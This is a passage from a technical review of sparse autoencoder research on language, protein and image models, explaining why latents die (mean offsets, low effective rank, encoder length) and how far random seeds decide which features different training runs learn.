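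Without these remedies, up to 90% of latents died in GPT-2 Small SAEs with two million latents and k = 32. The auxiliary loss and the matching encoder and decoder directions accounted for most of the improvement. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4.

### An offset that settles a latent's fate

The share of latents that die can vary widely with the network an SAE is trained on. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identically configured TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

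They traced much of this variation to dimensions of the activation vector that have a large, nearly constant value on every input. Let μ be the mean activation vector. With both biases at zero, a latent's score has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$s_j(x) = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose weight on that dimension is 0.01 has about 10 added to its score, and one with a weight of −0.01 has about 10 subtracted. The rest of the score has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never outweighs this constant. The first latent therefore fires on practically every input and the second on none. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that dimension respond to what the input contains.

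Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual dimensions. For real networks, they normalise each token's activation vector before measuring γ. A token's length multiplies every latent's score equally, so it does not affect which latents have the highest scores, but large differences in length would make γ look too small.

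The share of latents that start dead follows from γ in a few steps. For a random encoder direction of length 1 in D dimensions, the constant part of the score is approximately normally distributed across latents, with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√D. The varying part is approximately normal across inputs, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√D. In a test on N inputs, the largest value of the varying part will be about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution below v. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent therefore never has a positive score if its constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√D. The dimension D cancels, which leaves

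$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a positive score is not enough. When γ is large, the constant parts differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents have the highest scores on every input. To fire, a latent must at least once exceed the cut-off between the top k constant parts and the rest. For M latents, the cut-off lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/M) standard deviations above zero, so

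$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, so the formulas give Φ(−0.85), or about 20%, and Φ(1.57), or about 94%. Other values of γ give:

| γ | Never have a positive score | Never fire in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

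The last column includes the latents in the middle column, so at γ = 5 about 74% of latents have a positive score on some input but never reach the top 64.

On artificial data with a controlled offset, the shares of latents dead from ReLU and from TopK closely followed their formulas, though for TopK only once γ exceeded 3. Simon and colleagues then measured untrained SAEs on 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, which is strong for formulas with no fitted parameters.

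The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest value of the varying part was typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, so some inputs activated latents that the formula predicted would be dead.

### Two routes of revival

Many latents that start dead recover during training. Simon and colleagues studied this on artificial data, where they could set γ and freeze one part of the SAE at a time.

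A latent with positive scores that never reaches the top k can recover fairly quickly. The latents best aligned with the mean fire on every input and learn to reconstruct the offset, which requires large activations because their decoder directions have length 1. Once they have captured the offset, their activations fall, which lowers the cut-off and lets other latents into the top k. At γ = 20, this took about 200,000 training steps, and freezing the decoder bias made almost no difference.

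A latent whose score is always negative depends on the decoder bias. As the bias approaches μ, the encoder subtracts more of the offset and the score rises. With the bias frozen, these latents stayed dead for the whole of training. With a trainable bias, recovery depended on γ:

- At γ = 5 or below, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps.
- At γ = 20, it reached only about 90% after two million steps.
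- At γ = 30 or above, it reached 50–70% after two million steps, and 75–90% of all latents were still dead.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. A larger input makes the gradients of the encoder weights larger but not the gradient of the bias, so the latents learn the offset first. Once they reconstruct it, little error remains to move the bias. With all the latents frozen at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

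Whether dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the offset. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had γ near 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but the AlphaFold3 offset was 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

The auxiliary loss does not revive latents whose scores are always negative. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so these latents contribute nothing to ê and get no gradient. The loss does reach latents with positive scores outside the top k. It doesn't revive them sooner, but it stops many of them from becoming permanently negative. As the leading activations fall, the cut-off falls too and revives some latents, but training also pushes other latents' scores below zero. At γ = 20 without the auxiliary loss, about one latent became permanently negative in this way for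 every two that the falling cut-off revived. The auxiliary loss prevented nearly all of these deaths at γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30. At high γ, most of the permanently negative latents had been negative from the start.

### Starting from the centre

If the offset causes latents to die, removing it should prevent the deaths. Simon and colleagues removed it without an auxiliary loss, by starting the decoder bias at the centre of the activations, which is called mean-centring. At the start of training, 83% of latents on ESM3 were dead without mean-centring and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, mean-centring reduced the share from 98% to less than 5%. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with mean-centring. This is good evidence that the offset causes the deaths, because mean-centring changes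 only the starting value of one bias.

The choice of centre matters in some networks. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pull the arithmetic mean away from the other tokens' activations. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% with the arithmetic mean and none with the geometric median.

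Latents can still die during training after mean-centring. A high learning rate can push their scores below zero in a few large steps, and a strong sparsity penalty can do the same gradually. In a mean-centred ReLU SAE that started with no dead latents, the strongest L1 penalty tested killed about 80% of them. An offset probably doesn't explain the 90% of latents that Gao and colleagues found dead on GPT-2 Small, because their recipe already starts the decoder bias at the geometric median. Their dictionary was also very wide and sparse.

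### Activations that vary in few directions

After centring, latents can still die if nearly all the variation lies along a few directions. Latents aligned with those directions have scores that vary much more than the others, so the same latents keep reaching the top k. Simon and colleagues found an extreme case in Evo1, a genomic model, where 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the share of latents that started dead from 96% to 73%, and about 58% remained dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, eliminated the initial deaths but changed which errors the loss penalises most.

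A milder form is common in language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions the activations effectively use. Their measure, the effective rank, is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is direction i's share of the total when the standard deviations along all the main directions are added up. Two directions with equal standard deviations have an effective rank of 2. If one standard deviation is three times the other, the effective rank is about 1.75.

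In several language models, the effective rank was around 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream but only about 60% for attention outputs, the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on both kinds of activation in Llama 3.1 8B and found these shares of dead latents:

| Activations | Effective rank (of 4,096) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
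|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always had more dead latents than the residual stream of the same layer, and a low L0 made the problem much worse. Effective rank can't fully explain this, because the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of latents were dead in layer 15 and only 0.3% in layer 23. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. A mean offset may have contributed, because their recipe starts both biases at zero.

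Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, takes the starting directions partly from the data. They find the 768 directions with the most variation, put them in the columns of a matrix V, and project each random decoder direction onto the space they span:

$$d_j \leftarrow V V^{\top} d_j$$

The encoder again starts as the decoder's transpose. In layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, the average results over three seeds were:

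| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| TopK with the auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 |
| TopK with active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 |

A low count of dead latents does not guarantee that the live ones contribute much. The auxiliary loss revived about half the dictionary's latents but reduced the error by only 3%. In layer 7, the auxiliary loss left 98 latents dead, while active subspace initialisation left 5,308 dead but had the lower error.

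With a million latents, active subspace initialisation alone left many dead. Wang and colleagues reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1% by also changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, from the standard Adam to SparseAdam. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, which become outdated while a latent is inactive. SparseAdam updates these averages only when the latent has a gradient. The initialisation would probably not help much on Evo1, because Simon and colleagues found few dead latents only when they started the whole dictionary in one or two dimensions.

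### Cosine scoring and the results on Qwen

The length of an activation vector can also affect which latents survive. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that most modern language models normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information in its length. An ordinary SAE's dot products still grow with that length. Their encoder instead uses the score

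$$s_j(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a}\,\cos(x_c, w_j) + b_{\text{enc},j}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}$$

where training chooses a and b. If a is 0, the score depends only on direction, apart from the fixed scale and bias. If a is 1, it is an ordinary dot product with an encoder direction of length 1, multiplied by a constant. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, training settled on an a of about 0.26 when all latents shared one value. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Some dependence on length seems necessary. A version that used the plain cosine as the score left 97% of latents dead, because its activations were too small to reconstruct long vectors.

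Without an auxiliary loss, between 61% and 83% of the latents in ordinary BatchTopK SAEs died, depending on the layer of Qwen3-8B. Cosine scoring with a separate value of *a* for each latent reduced this to between 28% and 72%. These SAEs had 16,384 latents and trained on 50 million tokens.

Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead latents on all their language models, which seems to conflict with such high shares. But their models (GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT) were all much smaller than Qwen3-8B, and for each model they tried several learning rates and kept the SAE with the lowest error. Naihin and Stambler's BatchTopK SAEs also had no dead latents when trained with the auxiliary loss.

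Short training is probably not the main reason latents died on Qwen. After 500 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, a cosine-scored SAE in layer 27 had 2.39 times as many live latents as the ordinary one, so at least 58% of the ordinary SAE's latents must still have been dead. A mean offset is also an unlikely cause, because the decoder bias started at the geometric median.

Latents also die because ordinary SAEs don't constrain the length of their encoder directions. Latents with long encoder directions get high scores on most tokens and keep others out of the top k. With ordinary TopK, 91.7% of latents died on Qwen3-8B even with the auxiliary loss. Fixing the length of every encoder direction at 1 reduced this only to 80.5%, while cosine scoring reduced it to 6.1%. In a variant that selects the k scores with the largest absolute value, fixing the lengths reduced the dead share from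 92.4% to zero. Encoder length therefore explains the deaths well in that variant, but explains only a small part of them in ordinary TopK.

### What happens to the surviving latents

Dead latents make the dictionary narrower. If 75% of 8,192 latents are dead, only 2,048 remain. A narrow dictionary encourages hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features. A large mean offset can make this worse, because latents that fire on every input take up places in the top k without distinguishing between inputs.

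Simon and colleagues tested SAEs trained on ESM3 against 187 known protein concepts, counting a concept as detected if at least one latent matched it with an F1 score above 0.7. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents detected 73 concepts, while a mean-centred one with only 2,048 detected 100. In artificial data with a large offset, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.38 without centring and 0.97 with it. In 50 dimensions, the closest of 100 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE had learned almost nothing about the true directions. These results show that removing the offset helps, but they don't separate the benefit of having more live latents from the benefit of training each one better.

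The latents that stay alive can still look interpretable. In a test without the auxiliary loss, Naihin and Stambler had a language model rate live latents from two SAEs. It judged 82% interpretable in an ordinary SAE with 3,529 live latents (an estimated total of about 2,900) and 80% in a cosine-scored variant with 16,332 (about 13,100). The ordinary SAE's dead latents therefore mainly reduced the number of concepts its dictionary could cover. These ratings might miss hedging, however, because a latent that mixes two features that often occur together can still have a convincing description.

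## How far does the random seed decide which features are learned?

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights, which can determine which latents die, and it also affects what the surviving latents learn. When two SAEs of the same design are trained on the same activations from different seeds, many latents in one have a close counterpart in the other, but many do not. Estimates of the share of latents that match vary widely, partly because the SAEs differ and partly because researchers count matches differently.

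### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in SAE A with the most similar latent in SAE B, so several latents in A can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos\big(d_i^{A},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\big)$$

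Suppose A and B have two latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because the total similarity of those pairs (0.9 + 0.3) is higher than that of the alternative (0.2 + 0.8). If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching gives two matches and the Hungarian algorithm gives one.

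Most studies use 0.7 as the threshold, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never match this closely. But the threshold is lenient, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length. Two matched latents can therefore respond to somewhat different things.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had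 the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

When SAEs were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight SAEs. This share fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. If the share does level off, more runs would keep producing latents that no other run has, but nine seeds are few to extrapolate from.

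Some of these orphan latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and their directions had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for the contrast, and shared latents scored better on average, but it shows that a single SAE can miss a feature that another SAE of the same design finds.

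Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 latents and a k of 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

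This reappearance probability averaged about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

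These results look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Pythia 160M, feedforward layer | GPT-2, residual stream |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching rule | One-to-one, on encoder and decoder | Nearest neighbour, on decoder only |
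| Average share matched in one other run | 42% | 75% |
| Latents with few or no matches | 35% (none in 8 runs) | 8–10% (at most 4 in 95 runs) |

The choice between the Hungarian algorithm and nearest neighbours for matching latents explains almost none of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the methods. Some of the gap probably comes from the stricter test of requiring the encoder directions to match as well.

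Width is another likely cause, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. The model and layer matter too. At a width of 16,384, Gerasimov and colleagues classified 34% of latents as stable in layer 4 of GPT-2, 48% in layer 10, and 65% in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B. Training on a feedforward layer instead of the residual stream raised the overlap on GPT-2 but lowered it on Pythia, so its effect is less clear. Training length can't explain the gap, because longer training increases overlap and the SAEs with less overlap had trained for longer. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

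### Stability by SAE type

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
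| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The old ReLU design with an L1 penalty was by far the most stable across random seeds, but at an L0 of about 60 it explained much less of the variance than TopK. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

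In TopK SAEs, a higher k improved reconstruction but reduced stability. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect of k, and also found more overlap between L1-trained SAEs than between TopK ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose during training when k was 64 or 128 but stayed near zero when k was 256. These results fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that several dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well when L0 is too high. They also make absorption unlikely to be the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse at a low L0, where seeds agree more.

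Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found nearly the opposite ranking of designs. Their measure is the average absolute similarity over all pairs that the Hungarian algorithm finds:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|\cos\big(d_i^{A},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\big)\big|$$

The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. For SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

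| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead latents may explain much of the conflict. A dead latent keeps roughly its random starting direction, so it has no close match in another run, but it still counts towards the average similarity. If half of an SAE's latents were dead and matched at 0.1, while the live half matched at 0.85, the average would be about 0.48. Song and colleagues report many more dead latents for the L1 and JumpReLU designs on Pythia than for TopK and Gated, and the L1 design's distribution of similarities had a peak at zero. The L1 SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had many dead latents, because almost none of their latents were unstable.

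Leaving dead latents out of the comparison solves this problem. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this by keeping only latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a similarity above 0.1. No one has yet compared the designs on the same activations with such a filter. The evidence so far suggests that L1 is more stable when its latents stay alive, but no ranking holds across all the studies.

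### The case that consistency is attainable

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than giving a complete and universal list of the model's features. Song and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of SAE quality, because otherwise they have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch and can't easily replicate each other's findings.

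Their theoretical argument relies on the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition at sparsity k if two different sets of activations, each with at most k active latents, never produce the same vector. This requires any 2k of its directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An older theorem proves that two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both satisfy the condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset with at most k active latents per input.

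Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. It limits the number of active latents to k and reduces reconstruction error. Ideally, the encoder also learns to recover any set of k activations from the vector the decoder builds from them. If the encoder always did this, the spark condition would hold, because if two sets of activations produced the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them.

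The theorem covers an ideal case that real SAEs don't reach. They always leave some reconstruction error, and the number of inputs that the theorem uses is

$$n = k \binom{M}{k}^{2}$$

This is 940,800 for 16 latents and a k of 3, and about 10¹³³ for 16,384 latents and a k of 20. Training can succeed with far less data, so SAEs may still be consistent in practice, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

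In artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 inputs for the TopK latents to reach an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for the L1 design. Agreement between runs was worse when the number of latents differed from the number of features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the best 80 latents had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but whole dictionaries from two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity between runs was 0.60.

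How often a feature occurs also affects whether different seeds learn it, because training gives frequent features more of the dictionary. On Pythia, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common ones 0.96. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

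A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that two SAEs share 82% of their latents. However, about 83% of the TopK pairs on Pythia had a similarity above 0.58, which is broadly consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding of 75% above 0.7 on GPT-2. Song and colleagues' figures are also favourable, because they tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent one. The optimists and the sceptics disagree less about TopK SAEs than their conclusions suggest, since both find that most latents can recur and a substantial minority do not.

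### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make SAEs more stable by tying the dictionary to the data. On the image model DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.5. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder direction is a weighted average of data points:

$$d_j = \sum_{i} w_{ji}\, c_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

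The points c_i are usually the centres of clusters in the data, since using every data point would take too much computation. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each direction stays within the region that the points enclose. A relaxed version lets directions fall slightly outside this region. Fel and colleagues report that the relaxed version was much more stable than ordinary SAEs and reconstructed the activations about as well.

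Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from the starting point and not from the constraint. Every run used the same cluster centres, and each latent started at one of them, so the decoders were identical before training began. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison had different random starts. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same cluster centres as starting directions. Distance in this table is 1 minus the average similarity after Hungarian matching, so lower values mean closer agreement:

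| SAE | Starting decoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Sharing a start was enough to make ordinary SAEs agree more closely than archetypal ones. The researchers then gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint, which was meant to make runs agree, therefore slowed their agreement.

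The tests covered one class of photographs (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better under other conditions. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also tried them on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

Given these results, agreement between training runs is evidence that the data favour particular directions only if the runs started from different seeds. The Gemma Scope SAEs all started from a single seed, so agreement among them may reflect that shared start.

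A mean offset in the activations can also create false agreement, because dictionary directions built from those activations all point partly along the offset and so look alike whatever else they represent. On Pythia, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean.

In a second study, *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain the encoder instead, fixing the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. This leaves fewer ways for training runs to reach different solutions. With this constraint, SAEs on Gemma 2 2B agreed more closely across seeds throughout training, even without a shared initialisation. The method also eliminated nearly all dead latents, which alone would raise the average similarity, so it is hard to tell how much more consistent the live latents became.

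### How far decoder directions move

Runs with different random starts can only converge if their decoder directions move a long way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this movement early in the training of a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. After 5% of the training steps, most decoder directions had barely moved, although explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 or more to their starting directions.

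The researchers suggest that SAEs may be in a lazy training regime, in which many small adjustments reduce the loss without the network learning new directions. If so, the seed would largely determine the dictionary. But they measured how far the directions moved in only the first tenth of training, and directions that have hardly moved by then can still move later.

A simple calculation shows how much movement agreement requires. Suppose that a latent starts in direction r and moves towards a feature f, with r and f perpendicular and of length 1. After some training, its direction is

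$$d = \sqrt{1 - s^2}\; r + s f$$

where s is its similarity to the feature. If a latent in another run moves equally far towards f from an unrelated start, the two latents have a similarity of s². At a similarity of 0.8 to its start, s is 0.6 and the latents' similarity is only 0.36, too low to count as a match. To reach 0.7, s must be at least 0.84, and the similarity to the start can then be at most about 0.55.

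The stable latents on GPT-2 must therefore have moved much further than those Korznikov and colleagues observed. This doesn't contradict their measurements, because they studied different SAEs at a different stage of training. But it means that lazy training can't fully describe how an SAE trains if most of its latents reappear from unrelated seeds, though it could still describe the latents that don't reappear.

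### Many local optima, or many bases for one subspace

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss having many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. Different starting weights lead to different optima. This explains how two runs can end up with different dictionaries, but not whether one run found features that the other missed or both describe the same part of the activations with different directions.

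Gerasimov and colleagues examined how unstable latents differ from stable ones. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, typically described as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often responded to phrases, such as "so as to", and grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

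Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. The researchers silenced groups of stable latents, and groups of unstable latents four times as large to compensate for their lower firing rates. Silencing the stable latents still reduced explained variance much more and did more damage to GPT-2's predictions. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because the larger groups should have more than made up for the difference in firing (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%). However, the stable latents included more that fired very strongly.

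Researchers may be able to identify unstable latents from a single run instead of dozens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from one run, including how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, to predict which latents are stable. At a k of 64, the predictor would rank a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but unstable latents occupied a similar space in each SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents described those of other SAEs almost as well. Unstable latents also occupied a smaller space than stable ones. In sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59–65% of the full dimension for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones.

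The researchers therefore suggest that SAEs often learn different bases for the same subspace. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to produce every vector in the subspace. In a plane, any two directions that aren't parallel form a basis. Sparsity usually makes some bases better than others, but it may not favour a single basis when many features share a few dimensions.

A test of this used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and eight features were active at a time. TopK latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The consistency theorem doesn't apply to this data because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition whenever k is 2 or more.

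Rotation within the plane is probably only part of the explanation, even in this example. A threshold of 0.7 accepts any direction within about 45 degrees, so if another SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly every direction in the plane would have a match. A match rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane. The subspaces of different runs were more alike than expected by chance, but not identical.

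The GPT-2 evidence could also mean that each SAE learns a different selection from thousands of rare features, such as word fragments. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an effective rank of 59–65% is still 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A space that large could contain thousands of features, and it would recur between runs even though each SAE had found features that others missed. This would fit both the spelling-related descriptions and the lower consistency that Song and colleagues found when an SAE had too few latents.

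A shortage of latents may explain some of the instability in some layers, but it can't be the only cause. If it were the main cause, wider SAEs should be more stable. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% as the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536. But in layer 7 of Pythia 160M it rose from 6% to 47%, possibly because the extra latents were redundant or dead. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a choice between bases explains every unstable latent either.

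They also tested whether an SAE needs its unstable latents. They pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions with the highest reappearance probability. After brief training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It was slightly better at detecting a concept from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at isolating concepts (0.090 against 0.107). An SAE built from the least reproducible directions was much worse at reconstruction.

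Pooling requires training several SAEs to get one, but the resulting dictionary can avoid most unstable latents with little loss in reconstruction quality. During the brief training, however, some pooled latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often. These directions therefore seem to help reconstruction, even if an SAE can do almost as well without any particular set of them.

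## What do the training data, the training length and the loss change?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs with different seeds disagree because training stopped too early. They varied the training length of their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 9.8% at one billion tokens, their usual length, so training ten times as long lowered it by less than two percentage points. The share of stable latents kept rising, but ever more slowly. Longer training therefore seems to help latents that already reappear in many runs and to do little for those that reappear in almost none.

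### Reconstruction converges before the latents do

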